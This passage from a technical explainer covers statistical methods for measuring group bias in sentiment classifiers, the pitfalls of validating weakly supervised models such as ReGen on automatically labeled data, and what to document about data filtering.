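Matched sentences need a different calculation because the two versions share most of their words. If a template contains a word that alarms the classifier, it may flag both versions. Suppose the 1,000 sentences about each group form matched pairs:

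| | Version B flagged | Version B not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Version A flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Version A not flagged | 45 | 905 |

The classifier still flags 5 percent of the A versions and 9 percent of the B versions. But only the 50 pairs with different verdicts contribute to the gap, which is (45 − 5)/1,000, or 4 points. With $b = 45$, $c = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the margin is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.014,$$

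or 1.4 points instead of 2.2. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, asks whether a split of 45 to 5 could easily arise by chance, as if each of the 50 verdicts were a coin toss. For numerical scores, the equivalent is a paired t-test, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad used.

Even this margin is too small if the 1,000 pairs come from only ten templates, because sentences from the same template tend to produce the same mistake. To account for this, Wang and Song resampled whole templates with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For Hy4 Preview with the added definition, the excess for women was 6.7 points, with a 95 percent range of 4.1 to 9.6.

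Testing many groups also increases the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result even if the classifier has no bias. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did for all 438 of their tests.

### Validation without hand-labeled data

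Developers normally choose between versions of a classifier by testing them on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. Weak supervision makes this difficult because there are no hand-labeled examples to set aside. Yu and colleagues used about 10 percent of ReGen's automatically labeled passages for validation. These passages come from the same searches and filters as the training passages, so they share their biases.

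In an earlier example, 120 passages labeled "bad" and 30 labeled "great" mentioned a group, but 30 of the "bad" ones were really favorable. A tenth of these gives a validation set with 12 "bad" and 3 "great" passages about the group, of which 3 "bad" ones have the wrong label. The table compares three classifiers on these 15 passages:

| Classifier | Agrees with the automatic label | Actually correct |
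|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "negative" when the group appears | 12 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Makes no mistakes | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Reproduces every automatic label | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The prejudiced classifier gets the same score on the validation set as the perfect one, and a classifier that repeats the labeling mistakes scores higher than both. Adding more passages would not help if the same proportion had wrong labels.

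This probably did little harm to ReGen's published accuracy, because Yu and colleagues kept the same training settings for every task and measured final accuracy on separate test sets with reliable labels. The danger is greater if a developer uses automatic labels to choose a filter or its threshold. A validation set taken from the filtered passages will also lack the texts the filter removed, so the classifier trained on filtered data may look better simply because its test is easier.

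The developer should test every version of the classifier on the same human-labeled test set. The set should come from the kind of text the classifier will handle, with extra examples that mention the relevant groups, and the people labeling it should not see the automatic labels. If a classifier recognizes about 90 percent of favorable reviews, measuring the gap in that rate between two groups to within 5 percentage points takes about 280 favorable reviews per group. If half of all reviews are favorable, people have to label about 1,100 reviews, which takes 18 or 19 hours at a minute each.

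That much labeling weakens the case for weak supervision. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, ReGen performed about as well as a classifier fine-tuned on 128 to 256 labeled documents per class, which is at most 512 documents in total for a two-class task. A developer who labels 1,100 reviews could therefore use half of them to train a classifier about as accurate as ReGen's. But adding ReGen's passages to a few labeled examples improved accuracy in every setting tested, so the developer could also combine the two approaches. Some of the labeled reviews could be used for training, some for choosing the threshold, and the rest for the final test. The test set would also be useful for testing later versions of the classifier.

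### What to record

Someone who has to judge the classifier needs to know what the filter did as well as the final accuracy. The entries below use invented figures, most of them from earlier examples:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources | Amazon reviews, with the dates and the subset used; removed texts under ten words |
| Detector | Name and version, or the date of use if the service has no version numbers; full prompt for a language model |
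| Threshold and unit | Deleted passages with an identity-attack score of 0.5 or more; scored each passage separately |
| Removal by class | 360 of 3,000 "bad" passages; 60 of 3,000 "great" passages |
| Removal by group | 20 of 150 passages that mention the group; on reading, 14 were harmless |
| Corrections | Changed 30 labels from "bad" to "great"; then gave "bad" and "great" passages about the group weights of 0.83 and 1.25 |
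| Test sets | Source and number of texts for each group; who labeled them and with what instructions |
| Results | Accuracy and error rates by group for all four training sets; number of runs; margins of error |

The record should include tests that the classifier failed and groups with too few examples to test. Röttger and colleagues also published information about their annotators' training, background and demographics, which helps others judge the labels. The developer should keep a list of the deleted passages so that someone with a better detector can recheck them and restore any the filter removed by mistake.
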